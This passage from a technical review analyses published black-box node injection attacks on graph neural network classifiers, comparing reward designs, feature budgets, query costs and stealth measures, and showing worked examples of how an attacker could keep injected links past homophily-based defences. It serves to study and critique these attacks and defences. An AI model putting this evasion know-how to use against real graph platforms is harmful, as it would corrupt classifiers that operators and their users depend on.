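G2A2C's feature budget also means different things for binary and continuous features. The penalty depends on the size of the injected vector relative to the real feature matrix if features are binary, and on how far the distribution of generated values is from that of real ones if they are continuous. Ju and colleagues set the budget to 0 for all graphs in the main test. According to the printed formulas, a binary node meets this budget exactly only if it has no active features, while a continuous node meets it if its features follow the real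 distribution.

Continuous features also let the attacker combine many small changes. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the 602 features in the Reddit graph by half a standard deviation in the harmful direction. Each value still looks ordinary on its own, but if the features are independent, the shifts together move the node $0.5\sqrt{602} \approx 12$ standard deviations in that direction. An attacker who may activate 20 words can combine only 20 effects.

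Comparing G2A2C with OPTI gives the best support for Ju and colleagues' explanation. On Reddit and ogbn-products, G2A2C comes within 1.3 points of OPTI. On Citeseer, G2A2C reaches only 49.4%, while OPTI reaches 86.97% even with the smaller budget. This suggests that harmful binary vectors exist but that G2A2C often fails to find them. However, the two Citeseer tests used different parts of the graph and different training splits, so the 38-point difference reflects more than the difficulty of the search.

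### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would use one graph and one trained victim for both types of feature. A GCN trained on Citeseer's binary features also accepts fractions, so the attacker could submit either of the following:

- a vector of zeros and ones with at most 20 ones
- a vector of values between 0 and 1 whose sum is at most 20

These budgets match well. If the victim's output were linear in the injected features, the same vector would be best under both, with a 1 for each of the 20 most harmful words. Spreading the total over more words would only move weight to less harmful ones. A real GCN isn't linear, so the researchers should also run OPTI under both budgets to see how much the fractions help.

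They could then train G2A2C under both budgets. If OPTI did equally well with both but G2A2C did worse with binary features, jumps in the inputs would be making the search harder. If both attacks did worse with binary features by the same amount, the cause would be the permitted change. If neither did worse, something else would have to explain the gap between the original graphs, such as the larger changes that their continuous budgets allow. Repeating the G2A2C runs with the accuracy-based reward would show whether late rewards do more harm with binary features.

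Published comparisons don't yet do this. *Cluster Attack* (2021), another query-based attack, uses two small citation graphs for binary features and two large graphs for continuous ones, so the feature type again changes along with the graph. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Intruding with Words*. They converted the texts behind Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed into both 500 binary word features and continuous vectors from a language model, but their attackers could not query the victim.

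On Cora, the strongest attack with continuous vectors lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 31.1%. With binary features, the attack chose words and a language model wrote text containing them, which lowered accuracy from 86.5% to about 48%. The two attacks had different budgets, and Lei and colleagues found that the binary attack did more damage when it could use more words.

They also converted the continuous vectors back into text and encoded that text again. Accuracy then fell no lower than 65.8%, partly because the new vectors differed greatly from the intended ones. The binary attack was therefore stronger when the attacker had to submit actual text. Much of the advantage of continuous features in this experiment came from vectors that the attacker couldn't reproduce with a real document.

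### What a critic can repair

A critic reduces noise in the policy gradient, but it can't distinguish between failures that have the same reward. If an attacker has tried only 2, 0 and -1 on the toy victim with a label-based reward, the critic learns to predict 0 and every advantage is 0.

Once some attacks have succeeded, a critic that sees the victim's scores can learn which graphs are close to a change of class. Whether this helps depends on how the attacker uses its predictions. Suppose an edge raises the predicted return from 0.2 to 0.6, but the attack then fails. GA2C subtracts the prediction from the actual return, so the edge's advantage is $0 - 0.2 = -0.2$ and training makes the edge less likely. Many other actor-critic methods use the critic's next prediction in place of the remaining return:

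$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = 0 + 0.95 \cdot 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.37$$

This gives the edge credit for its progress. But if the attack ends after one edge, there is no next prediction to use.

### What a shaped reward can repair

Reward shaping adds a reward for progress before the final outcome. *Learning to Compress Graphs via Dual Agents for Consistent Topological Robustness Evaluation* (2025) uses it for removing nodes from a graph, where the value of each removal becomes clear only at the end. A separate network learns to divide the final return among the steps. This helps with delayed feedback, but it requires final returns that differ, so it doesn't help when every attack fails and earns 0.

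A badly chosen shaping reward can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed potential-based shaping in 1999 to prevent this. The agent assigns each state a potential $\Phi$, a number that measures progress, and adds

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward. Without a discount, the intermediate potentials cancel, and only those at the start and end remain. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) points out that in this case the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the process has a single end state. An attack can end in many different graphs, so all of them would need the same potential, such as 0.

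The loss-based reward in GA2C has the same form without a discount, with the victim's loss as the potential. But the final loss counts in full, and the extra reward for changing the class doesn't always outweigh it. Suppose the victim gives the original class a probability of 0.9 on a graph with seven classes, and the extra reward is 1. An attack that lowers this probability to 0.15 and leaves every other class just below it gets a total reward of 1.79 without changing the prediction. An attack that lowers it to 0.49 and raises another class to 0.51 changes the prediction but gets only 1.61. The loss that OPTI uses, which compares the original class with the most probable other class, would correctly rank the second attack higher.

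However, shaping that preserves the best policy would be useless in the test with one node and one edge. If every end state has a potential of 0, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever features or edge the attacker chooses. The loss-based reward helps here because it gives different failed attacks different scores, which also changes the attacker's objective.

Even a reward based on scores can be nearly flat. If an edge lowers the probability of the original class from 0.9999 to 0.999, the loss rises by only 0.0009. But the odds in favour of the class fall from 9,999:1 to 999:1, a quarter of the way to even odds on a logarithmic scale. A reward based on log-odds would reflect this progress if the victim model returns enough decimal places.

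Experiments in cyber defence suggest that more frequent rewards aren't always better. *Less is more?* (Hicks, 2025) reports that agents trained with sparse rewards defended a simulated network better, and trained more stably, than agents given a typical dense reward. The most effective sparse reward was for keeping the network uncompromised. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) also reports more reliable training with sparse rewards, though one version performed poorly on average. These results may differ from GA2C's because a defender finds its first reward more easily. It can earn one while the network is still intact, whereas an attacker on a graph starts with an unchanged prediction and has to find a successful attack first.

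### What a relaxation can repair

A relaxation such as Gumbel-softmax smooths the attacker's choice of features but not the victim's outputs. A label-only toy victim returns "positive" for both -1 and -1.2, so choosing values in between gives the attacker no new information. If the attacker rounds the features before each query, as G2A2C does, the inputs also change in jumps.

An attacker can remove those jumps by submitting the fractional features themselves, but this changes what the attack is allowed to do. As Lan and Yuan describe it, TIRBA produces each feature with a sigmoid and doesn't round it, so every feature of an injected node on Cora is above 0. The paper defines the feature budget as a limit on the number of features above 0, but the penalty used in training limits their sum.

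In Lan and Yuan's tests on a GCN, TIRBA beats G2A2C by 20 to 31 points on the three graphs with binary features and by 7.5 points on Pubmed. TIRBA's fractional features may account for part of the larger lead on the binary graphs. Other possible reasons are that TIRBA guides its features towards another class and that G2A2C leaves less room for improvement on Pubmed. Rounding TIRBA's features before each query would show how much of the lead depends on feature values that a real document could not have.

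## Choosing features and edges together without being noticed

An injected node's features have no effect until an edge carries them to the target, and that edge does little harm if the features are harmless. For example, the toy victim's score is 0.5 before the attack. A new neighbour with the value 0 lowers the score to 0.375, and a node with the value -2 that links only to an unrelated node leaves it at 0.5. The class changes only if the node has the value -2 and links to the target. An attacker who chooses features and edges separately can therefore make a good choice of one and see no benefit from it.

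### How much the combination adds

Ju and colleagues tested this on GA2C by replacing its generated features, its learned links, or both with random ones. The table gives the GCN's accuracy with three injected nodes per target.

| Features | Links | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 69.1% | 80.2% | 77.2% |
| Learned | Random | 63.1% | 75.8% | 70.9% |
| Random | Learned | 64.4% | 76.3% | 71.5% |
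| Learned | Learned | 51.8% | 57.1% | 52.8% |

On Cora, learned features alone lower accuracy by 4.4 points more than the fully random attack does, and learned links alone lower it by 3.9 points more. The full attack, which learns both, lowers it by 23.1 points more, compared with 8.3 for the sum of the two separate effects. The joint drop also exceeds the sum on Citeseer (17.3 against 10.7 points) and Pubmed (24.4 against 12.0). On Cora, the joint drop is twice the sum with one injected node and 2.8 times the sum with three.

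Part of the reason is that a GNN multiplies the injected features by a weight that depends on the links. If better features double the push towards a wrong class and better links double its weight, the two together quadruple the push. But the combined drop in accuracy could exceed the sum of the separate drops even if the effects on class scores only added up. If each improvement lowers a target's score by 0.3, neither alone changes the class of a target that starts at 0.5, but both together do. Comparing the victim's class scores would distinguish the two explanations, but the preprint reports only accuracy.

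The figures probably also overstate what good links contribute. GA2C may gain from stopping as soon as the class changes, as in the test with one injected node. Its node generator also learned its features alongside the edge sampler rather than with random links.

The problem also arises when a language model computes node features from text. *GraphTextack* (2025), which presents an injection attack on such systems, notes that most existing attacks on them change either the links or the text, but not both.

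The easiest approach is to always link the injected node to the target, so the attacker only has to choose features. The main tests of three later attackers, G2-SNIA, TEANI and TIRBA, use this setup.

### G2-SNIA

In *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present G2-SNIA, an attacker that must make the victim model assign a particular class to the target node, which is harder than causing any misclassification. G2-SNIA injects one node, links it to the target, and then chooses the injected node's binary features.

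Because the edge is already there, each added word changes the victim's answer and can earn a reward of its own:

$$r_t = \ln p_{t+1} - \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the probabilities the victim assigns to the desired class before and after the new word. A word that raises this probability from 0.05 to 0.20 gives a reward of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

The policy receives two vectors. One combines the features of the target and its neighbours, including the injected node, with the weights of a GCN layer. The other is the average of such vectors over all nodes that the victim assigns to the desired class. The policy uses both to compute a probability for each word not yet chosen. It draws the next word with the Gumbel-max trick during training and takes the most probable word during testing. Each draw is a discrete choice with a known probability, so the score-function gradient applies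 directly to the feature choices without relaxation, which avoids the gap in G2A2C's printed equations.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that updates the policy several times on the same batch of queries. Repeated updates could move the policy too far from the one that produced the batch, so PPO limits them. Let $\rho$ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\hat{A}$ its advantage. The loss is

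$$\mathcal{L}_p = -\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.9,\,1.1)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where clip moves values outside the range to its nearest end. If a good word had a probability of 0.20, the loss rewards raising it to 0.22 but nothing beyond that until the attacker has collected a new batch.

The table compares G2-SNIA with GB-FGSM, an attack that also adds one word at a time but picks the word with the largest gradient. GB-FGSM can take this gradient from a surrogate or from the victim. GCNII is a deeper variant of the GCN, and DBLP is a citation graph with 16,191 papers in four classes. Each figure is the share of targets that end up in the class the attacker wants, averaged over all possible choices of that class.

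| Graph | Victim | GB-FGSM, surrogate | GB-FGSM, victim's gradient | G2-SNIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 75.2% | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| Cora | GCNII | 47.3% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Citeseer | GCNII | 47.0% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| DBLP | GCN | 75.7% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| DBLP | GCNII | 68.8% | 72.2% | 73.0% |

Without an attack, the average would be 14.3% on Cora, because every target is already in one of the seven classes.

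The surrogate is a simplified GCN. Its gradient works almost as well as the victim's own when the victim is a GCN, but using it lowers GB-FGSM's success rate by 3 to 15 points on GCNII. G2-SNIA recovers this loss using only the victim's outputs. Success also depends heavily on the desired class. Against GCNII on Cora, G2-SNIA moved 83.5% of targets into the largest class but only 16.8% into the smallest. Before the attack, these classes contained 29.5% and 3.7% of the targets.

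G2-SNIA needs many queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate that on Citeseer, with a GCN as the victim, it overtook the best surrogate-based attack after about 21 attempts for each pair of target and class. They call this minimal compared with the number of possible feature vectors. But each attempt can add as many as 54 words and requires one query per word. Based on their settings, training had used about 6.6 million queries by then across the 6,000 pairs, or roughly 1,100 per pair. Their calculation also implies that training and testing used the same 1,000 targets, so the results do not show how well the policy handles new ones.

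G2-SNIA's feature budget is generous too. The injected node may have as many active features as the real node with the most.

### TEANI

*Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) presents TEANI (Targeted Evasion Attack via Node Injection), which works under a tighter budget. TEANI also links the injected node to the target, adds one feature at a time and learns with PPO. However, it tries to cause any wrong prediction, and it can add only roughly the average number of features per node in the graph. The reward for each feature is the increase in the victim's classification loss, plus a bonus if the predicted class changes. The episode ends when the class changes, so an easy target may need only a few features. In two examples, one injected node had five features and the other had one.

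To make the node less conspicuous, Zhao and Zhang add a similarity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \big(1 - \cos(\bar{x}_v,\, x_v)\big)^2$$

Here $x_v$ is the target's feature vector and $\bar{x}_v$ is the weighted sum of the features in its neighbourhood, which now includes the injected node. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have no words in common. The loss therefore favours injected features similar to the target's.

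It is unclear how this loss trains the policy. The loss depends on the features already chosen, and PPO learns from stored graphs in which those features are fixed numbers. For it to have an effect, the program would have to recompute the features and pass a gradient back through the draws. Zhao and Zhang mention a straight-through estimator, which could do this, but they do not describe such a step or report results without the loss.

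TEANI made a GCN misclassify 59.7% of targets on Cora, 64.2% on Citeseer and 47.6% on Cora-ML. These rates are 13 to 23 points above those listed for G2A2C. Against APPNP, a GNN that spreads class predictions across several steps of the graph, the lead is only 0.5 to 3.1 points. The rates listed for G2A2C, TDGIA and G-NIA against a GCN and a GAT on Cora match those in the G2A2C paper to the decimal, so Zhao and Zhang may have taken them from there. In that case, TEANI attacked a different trained model from the other three attacks.

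Even when limited to ten features, TEANI caused over 40% of targets on Cora to be misclassified. With five injected nodes per target, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell below 10%.

### How TIRBA coordinates its choices

Lan and Yuan argue that attackers coordinate features and edges poorly when they generate the features first and choose the edges afterwards. TIRBA still works in this order, but it uses a shared encoder for both steps.

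Two graph attention networks read the target's neighbourhood. One produces a representation $h_a$ for choosing features, and the other produces $h_e$ for choosing edges. The encoder joins the two vectors end to end and adds a representation $e_t$ of the target:

$$\tilde{h}_a = (h_a \,\|\, h_e) + e_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_e = (h_e \,\|\, h_a) + e_t$$

A second attention layer then processes each result. This gives the node generator the same information about the links as the edge sampler, which later also receives the generated features.

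The second addition is class-centre guidance. TIRBA looks up the class that the victim considers second most likely for the target, since that class should be the easiest to reach. It averages the features of accessible nodes assigned to that class and adds this average, $C$, to the generator's logits $z$:

$$z_g = z + \alpha\,C$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. If a word occurs in 30% of the class's documents and $\alpha$ is 5, its logit rises by 1.5, which multiplies its odds by about 4.5. An average of binary features is never negative, so the guidance can raise a word's odds but not lower them.

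The third addition concerns the critic, which predicts the return from the target's representation $h_t$, the average representation $h_n$ of its original neighbours, and the difference between them:

$$V = \text{MLP}\big(h_t \,\|\, h_n \,\|\, (h_t - h_n)\big)$$

The MLP is a small neural network. Lan and Yuan expect the difference to reveal the local anomaly that an injected node causes. The reward is again the increase in the victim's loss.

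### What TIRBA's results test

The table gives misclassification rates for TEANI and TIRBA on the graphs and victims that both papers use. Each attack injects one node and links it only to the target.

| Graph | Victim | Clean (TEANI's test) | TEANI | Clean (TIRBA's test) | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 18.4% | 59.7% | 19.8% | 63.8% |
| Cora | GAT | 16.1% | 58.0% | 21.0% | 51.1% |
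| Cora | APPNP | 15.0% | 39.5% | 31.4% | 68.7% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.7% | 64.2% | 31.6% | 74.0% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 27.5% | 70.4% | 31.3% | 64.1% |
| Citeseer | APPNP | 24.3% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 68.3% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 14.1% | 47.6% | 21.5% | 58.9% |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 16.1% | 37.1% | 18.6% | 47.0% |
| Cora-ML | APPNP | 15.3% | 36.4% | 24.8% | 54.9% |

TIRBA raises the error rate more than TEANI in seven of the nine cases, and TEANI raises it more in the other two, which use a GAT on Cora and Citeseer. The APPNP victim made twice as many errors on the clean Cora graph in TIRBA's test as in TEANI's, so the two papers trained it differently and their results aren't directly comparable. TIRBA's highest error rate, 94.0%, comes from a GAT on Pubmed, where a random node already caused a rate of 63.4%.

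None of these results test TIRBA's learned choice of edges, because the only edge is fixed. Lan and Yuan varied the edge budget on Cora and Pubmed, and the misclassification rate rose before levelling off, but this compares more edges with fewer, not learned edges with random ones. TIRBA stops once the class changes, so a larger budget gives it more attempts, which could raise the rate even if the extra edges were poorly chosen. A better test would allow four edges and replace the learned endpoints with random neighbours of the target.

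In their ablation on Cora and Citeseer, Lan and Yuan removed each addition in turn. Removing class-centre guidance weakened the attack most, and removing the shared encoder or the difference in the critic also weakened it. Since their experiments used one node and one edge, the shared encoder can only have helped by improving the features, so the ablation is not evidence that coordinating features with edges helps.

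The benefit of the difference-based critic is also hard to explain. The network already receives $h_t$ and $h_n$, and its first layer can subtract one from the other, so the difference adds no new information. Supplying it directly could still make learning easier, but a valid baseline has to be computed before the edge is chosen, and in the one-edge test there is no anomaly at that point for the difference to reveal.

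The G2-SNIA paper provides independent support for the importance of class-centre guidance. In it, Chen, Zhang and colleagues included a simple attack, MostAttr, that fills the injected node with the most common words of the desired class. It needs no training, only the victim's predictions on the clean graph. On Cora, a GCN put an average of 41.2% of targets in the desired class under MostAttr, compared with 14.3% without an attack and 76.0% under G2-SNIA. On Citeseer, the figures were 37.1%, 16.7% and 81.5%. Using typical words of another class therefore achieves about a third to two fifths of the trained attacker's gain over no attack, which makes those words a good starting point for a trained attacker.

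### Whether TIRBA keeps to its feature budget

Lan and Yuan do not describe rounding TIRBA's features before the victim receives them. Without rounding, all 1,433 features of a node injected into Cora count as active under the paper's own definition, so the attack exceeds its feature budget unless the code contains a rounding step that the paper omits.

The training penalty on the sum of the feature values does not force each value to be 0 or 1. With a budget of 20, a node with 20 words set to 1 incurs no penalty, and neither does a node with 1,433 entries of about 0.014. Rounding would leave the first node unchanged but remove all the second node's words. A platform could detect fractional features without any special defence, by checking that every feature is 0 or 1.

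### What counts as unnoticeable

Budgets are meant to keep an attack unnoticeable. "Unnoticeable" is hard to define for a graph because people cannot judge changes to it by eye, as they can with a slightly altered photograph. Researchers therefore compare the injected node with real nodes by features, number of links, or similarity to neighbours.

The simplest rule is to limit the number of features, but this only excludes nodes with too many. Zhao and Zhang cite a TEANI node with a single feature, far below the average, as a sign of stealth. If real documents contain a dozen words or more, a document with one word is as unusual as a document with a hundred. A limit based on the distribution of feature counts would exclude both.

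Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, try to impose such a limit. Their attacker, an actor-critic method with Gumbel-softmax features and a learned edge sampler, pays a penalty for the distance between the injected features and those of real nodes near the target. They base the penalty on optimal transport, which measures the cost of turning one distribution into another. For a single injected vector $x$ and $n$ real ones $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the penalty is

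$$\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma_j\, \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j \gamma_j = 1$$

As printed, this penalty is the squared distance to the nearest real node, because the minimum puts all the weight there. In standard optimal transport, each real node would have the fixed weight $1/n$. The toy target's two neighbours have the values 1 and -0.5, so the printed penalty is zero at either value, but the standard penalty is lowest at their average, 0.25. With binary features, the average would usually be a vector of fractions.

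Degree limits keep an injected node's number of links within the normal range. A single link is unremarkable in a citation graph, but several injected nodes can change the target's degree. If TEANI adds five nodes to a target with four neighbours, the target ends up with nine, five of which have no other link. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that many injections that look normal individually can add up to a visible anomaly across a whole graph. They train a second network to tell attacked graphs from real ones and penalise the attacker when that network succeeds.

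The third comparison uses homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other. Papers mostly cite papers on related subjects, and most GNNs depend on this. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define the homophily of a node $u$ as

$$h_u = \cos(r_u, x_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, x_j$$

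where $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of its neighbours and $d_u$ their number. If an injected node links only to the target, its homophily is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors. For binary features, this is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. A node with 20 words that shares two of them with a 16-word target has a homophily of $2/\sqrt{320} \approx 0.11$.

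Chen, Yang and colleagues call an attack homophily-unnoticeable if the distribution of $h_u$ over the whole graph shifts by no more than a set amount. This is a weak condition for an attack on one target, because injecting a single node into Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, barely changes the distribution, whatever the node's features. An individual edge is better evidence of the attack than the distribution is, and a defence can remove it.

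### Defences that remove dissimilar links

Chen, Yang and colleagues first prove that injecting nodes can do at least as much harm as modifying edges, with the same or a smaller budget. They assume a GNN without activation functions and an optimal attacker. Wherever a modifier would add an edge between two nodes, the injector can put a new node between them, give it features with the same effect, and then improve those features.

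Optimising the injected node's features by gradient descent improves the attack but also exposes it, because the node becomes less and less similar to its target. A defender can compare the two nodes joined by each link and ignore the link if they are dissimilar. In an idealised setting where a node's features depend only on its class, Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that this defence makes injection no more harmful than edge modification. In their experiments with GNNGuard, an existing defence that works this way, injection did little or no damage, while edge modification still changed some predictions.

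Attackers can adapt. Chen, Yang and colleagues add homophily to the attacker's objective, so that the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\, \bar{h}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the victim makes errors, $\bar{h}$ is the average homophily of the injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. They call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). The extra term can't make the best possible attack on an undefended model stronger, since it rules out some of the most harmful features. But the edges are more likely to survive the defence. In tests with 38 defended models on six datasets, attacks with HAO broke the defences based on homophily and did better than earlier injection attacks.

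A small calculation suggests why the defence is easy to evade when features are binary. If it removes every link with a similarity below 0.1 and the target has 16 words, an injected node with 20 words needs to share only two of them with the target, which leaves 18 for the attack. An attacker who knows about the defence therefore gives up a tenth of the feature budget to evade it.

An attacker that learns from queries may not need to know about the defence in advance, but it would face the flat rewards described earlier. If the first word it adds doesn't occur in the target, the similarity is 0, the defence removes the link, and the victim's answer doesn't change, so the reward is 0 for every such word. If it starts with a shared word, the link survives and up to five harmful words can follow. A sixth lowers the similarity to 0.094, which removes the link and undoes all the damage. G2-SNIA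 and TEANI could in principle learn from this sudden loss to add a second shared word, whereas an attacker using an undefended surrogate would not see the loss.

### Recent attackers and defended victims

This possible advantage of learning from the victim has not been tested for the three attackers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave defended GNNs to future work, and neither Zhao and Zhang nor Lan and Yuan attack one. TEANI's similarity loss might help against a defence based on homophily, if that loss influences the policy at all.

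TIRBA's class-centre guidance probably makes the injected node easier to detect, because it fills the node with words typical of a different class from the target's. Lan and Yuan say they designed their critic to capture the broken homophily that injected edges cause, and a defender could look for the same signal. It is hard to predict how much such a defence would weaken TIRBA, because related classes share many words and TIRBA's fractional features overlap at least slightly with those of every target. On Cora, a vector with the same small value for every word has a similarity of 0.11 to a document with 18 words, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.1.

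*Devil's Hand* (2025) comes closer to a test of stealth, though in a different setting. It describes a poisoning attack on graph learning systems whose users add noise to their own data to protect their privacy. The paper compares homophily before and after the attack and concludes that the attack is highly resistant to homophily-based defences, because its features and links disturb the graph much less than those of typical attacks. But similar homophily distributions are weaker evidence of this resistance than the accuracy of a model that removes suspicious links, since a few unusual edges can leave a large graph's distribution almost unchanged.

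Zhang and colleagues report that JANUS is more effective and stealthier than earlier attacks. They criticise HAO for relying on homophily, which they see as only an indirect measure of how natural a node looks. The criticism is fair, but their own penalties are also indirect. If a second network fails to recognise the attack during training, that shows only that the attacker can fool that network. A defender could train another network on different signs, such as several new neighbours with no other links.

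## Whether the results show that reinforcement learning is needed

Ju and colleagues give a short argument for using reinforcement learning. The attacker cannot see the victim model's gradients, so it has to learn from the model's outputs. Features and links are discrete, which gradient methods often handle poorly. Reinforcement learning also suits the attack because it is a sequence of decisions, in which the attacker first creates a node and then links it.

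Because the gradients are hidden, the attacker can't differentiate the victim, but it could still learn from queries without reinforcement learning. The sequence of decisions is a weaker reason to use reinforcement learning than it seems, because the attacker chooses the order and the victim only receives the complete graph. An attacker could pick the features and links together, query the victim once, and then try something else. In these experiments, the victim also returns the same output for the same graph every time, and the attacker can freely go back to any earlier graph, whereas someone training a robot usually has neither advantage.

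The main tests also require very little sequential decision-making. With one node and one edge, G2A2C makes two decisions per target, while TIRBA makes only one because its edge is fixed.

G2A2C beats the best competing attack on each of eight graphs by 1.1 to 6.8 points, but none of those competitors learns from the victim model's outputs. The comparison therefore shows that this feedback is useful, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the best way to use it. Testing that would require comparing G2A2C with other methods that use the same feedback, some of which already existed. Ju and colleagues call their work on G2A2C the first on black-box node injection without a surrogate's gradient, but *Cluster Attack* had described such an attack in 2021.

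### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for problems where each trial is expensive. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, use it in an attack called GRABNEL on victims that assign one class to a whole graph. The attacker sees class scores and proceeds as follows:

1. Describe each altered graph tried so far by counting its local patterns, such as nodes with a certain label and certain neighbours.
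2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the attack loss from these counts, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. Use the regression to look for a graph, one edge away from the current one, with a high predicted loss or an uncertain prediction. A genetic algorithm does this without querying the victim.
4. Query the victim about that graph and refit the regression.
5. When the queries for this edge run out, keep the most damaging change and start on the next edge. A later step can undo an earlier one.

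An attack may change a number of edges equal to at most 3% of the square of the number of nodes. It may make 40 queries per permitted change, up to 20,000 per graph. A graph with 40 nodes therefore allows 48 changes and 1,920 queries. The table gives the victim's accuracy on three sets of graphs. GIN is another common GNN. The gradient attack has access to the victim's parameters.

| Graphs | Victim | No attack | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Gradient | GRABNEL |
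|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | GCN | 50.5% | 47.4% | 47.8% | 39.3% | 45.2% |
| IMDB-M | GIN | 48.9% | 40.4% | 39.7% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| PROTEINS | GCN | 71.7% | 19.5% | 14.9% | 50.6% | 10.8% |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 70.5% | 23.2% | 15.5% | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| COLLAB | GCN | 79.7% | 67.0% | 58.6% | 36.7% | 35.4% |
| COLLAB | GIN | 80.8% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 54.0% | 57.3% |

GRABNEL beats random search and the genetic algorithm in all six cases, and the white-box gradient attack in three. So a method without a policy can work when gradients are hidden and edges are discrete.

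Random search does surprisingly well on PROTEINS, probably because the budget is large. In the example with 40 nodes, the attacker can change 48 of the 780 node pairs. Wan and colleagues also tested random search that commits to one edge at a time. Its final success rate was very high on some tasks, although the full method needed fewer queries. An attacker can therefore benefit from splitting the attack into steps without learning a policy.

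Wan and colleagues also compared GRABNEL with RL-S2V, and they describe GRABNEL as much more query-efficient than both RL-S2V and ReWatt. They object that both reinforcement-learning attackers must first train on a separate set of graphs, which takes many queries, whereas GRABNEL starts afresh on each graph.

In one test, GRABNEL injected nodes to attack a fake-news detector that classifies a Twitter discussion based on the accounts taking part. The attacker could add up to 5% more accounts, with features typical of new users and no more links than an average account. GRABNEL reduced the detector's effectiveness by a third. Random search also did reasonably well, because the discussions were small enough for it to try most options.

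### Testing one feature at a time

Cluster Attack injects a few nodes and links each of several targets to exactly one of them. On graphs with binary features, the attacker links a trial node with random features to a target and flips the trial node's features one at a time. Each flip uses one query, and the attacker keeps it only if it lowers the attack loss. This gives a harmful feature vector for each target. The attacker then groups targets with similar vectors, links each group to one injected node, and refines that node's features with more flips.

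The attack needs access only to the targets, their neighbours and the injected nodes, whereas G2A2C uses the whole graph. *Cluster Attack* reports success rates for four injected nodes, and the other two columns come from its formula for the query budget.

| Graph | Targets | Total queries | Queries per target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 99% |
| Cora | 10 | 20,100 | 2,000 | 72% |
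| Citeseer | 3 | 25,900 | 8,600 | 100% |
| Citeseer | 10 | 51,800 | 5,200 | 70% |
| arXiv | 12 | 56,000 | 4,700 | 67% |
| Reddit | 12 | 21,000 | 1,800 | 15% |

On Cora and Citeseer, success means moving the target into a chosen class, which random injection did for at most 8% of targets. On the other two graphs, any change of class counts as success. The attack still worked well on the citation graphs with 40% of the queries, which on Cora was about 800 queries per target for ten targets.

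These rates aren't directly comparable with G2A2C's. *Cluster Attack* constrains nodes and edges but not the number of active features, so an injected node could contain far more words than a real document.

The Reddit result also shows how much the choice of graph matters. TDGIA made a GCN misclassify 91.8% of targets on the Reddit subgraph in G2A2C's tests, but succeeded on only 9% in this test. Four nodes had to attack twelve targets, which is harder, but this test also used the full graph, where nodes average about 100 neighbours, compared with 3.7 in the subgraph.

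### Zeroth-order optimisation

For continuous features, Cluster Attack estimates a slope from the victim's scores, which is called zeroth-order optimisation. The attacker adds random noise to the injected features $x$, queries the victim, and computes

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\,\mathcal{L}(x + \sigma Z_i)$$

where each $Z_i$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets its size.

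This is the score-function gradient in another form. If a policy draws features from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $Z/\sigma$. Multiplying it by the loss and averaging gives the same formula. G2A2C also draws continuous features from a normal distribution, but a network computes the mean from the target's neighbourhood. Unlike zeroth-order search, such a policy can therefore use queries about one target to improve the attack on another.

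Cluster Attack reduces the noise without a critic by testing each random change in both directions and using the difference. On the toy victim at $x = 0$, with $\sigma = 0.1$, the true slope of the score is 0.25. The standard deviation of the estimated slope is about 3.8 with one query and 0.35 with a pair of opposite changes.

GZOO, a 2025 node injection attack, also uses zeroth-order optimisation. Lan and Yuan cite it, along with Cluster Attack and QUGIA, but do not compare TIRBA with any of the three.

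QUGIA, which chooses links by a fixed rule, offers a more direct comparison. It beat G2A2C when both were allowed the same maximum number of queries per node, though in attacks on the whole test set rather than on single targets.

### Attacks that see only labels

If the victim model returns only labels, a small change to the graph usually leaves the label the same. An attacker can still get graded feedback by measuring how large a change is needed to flip the label.

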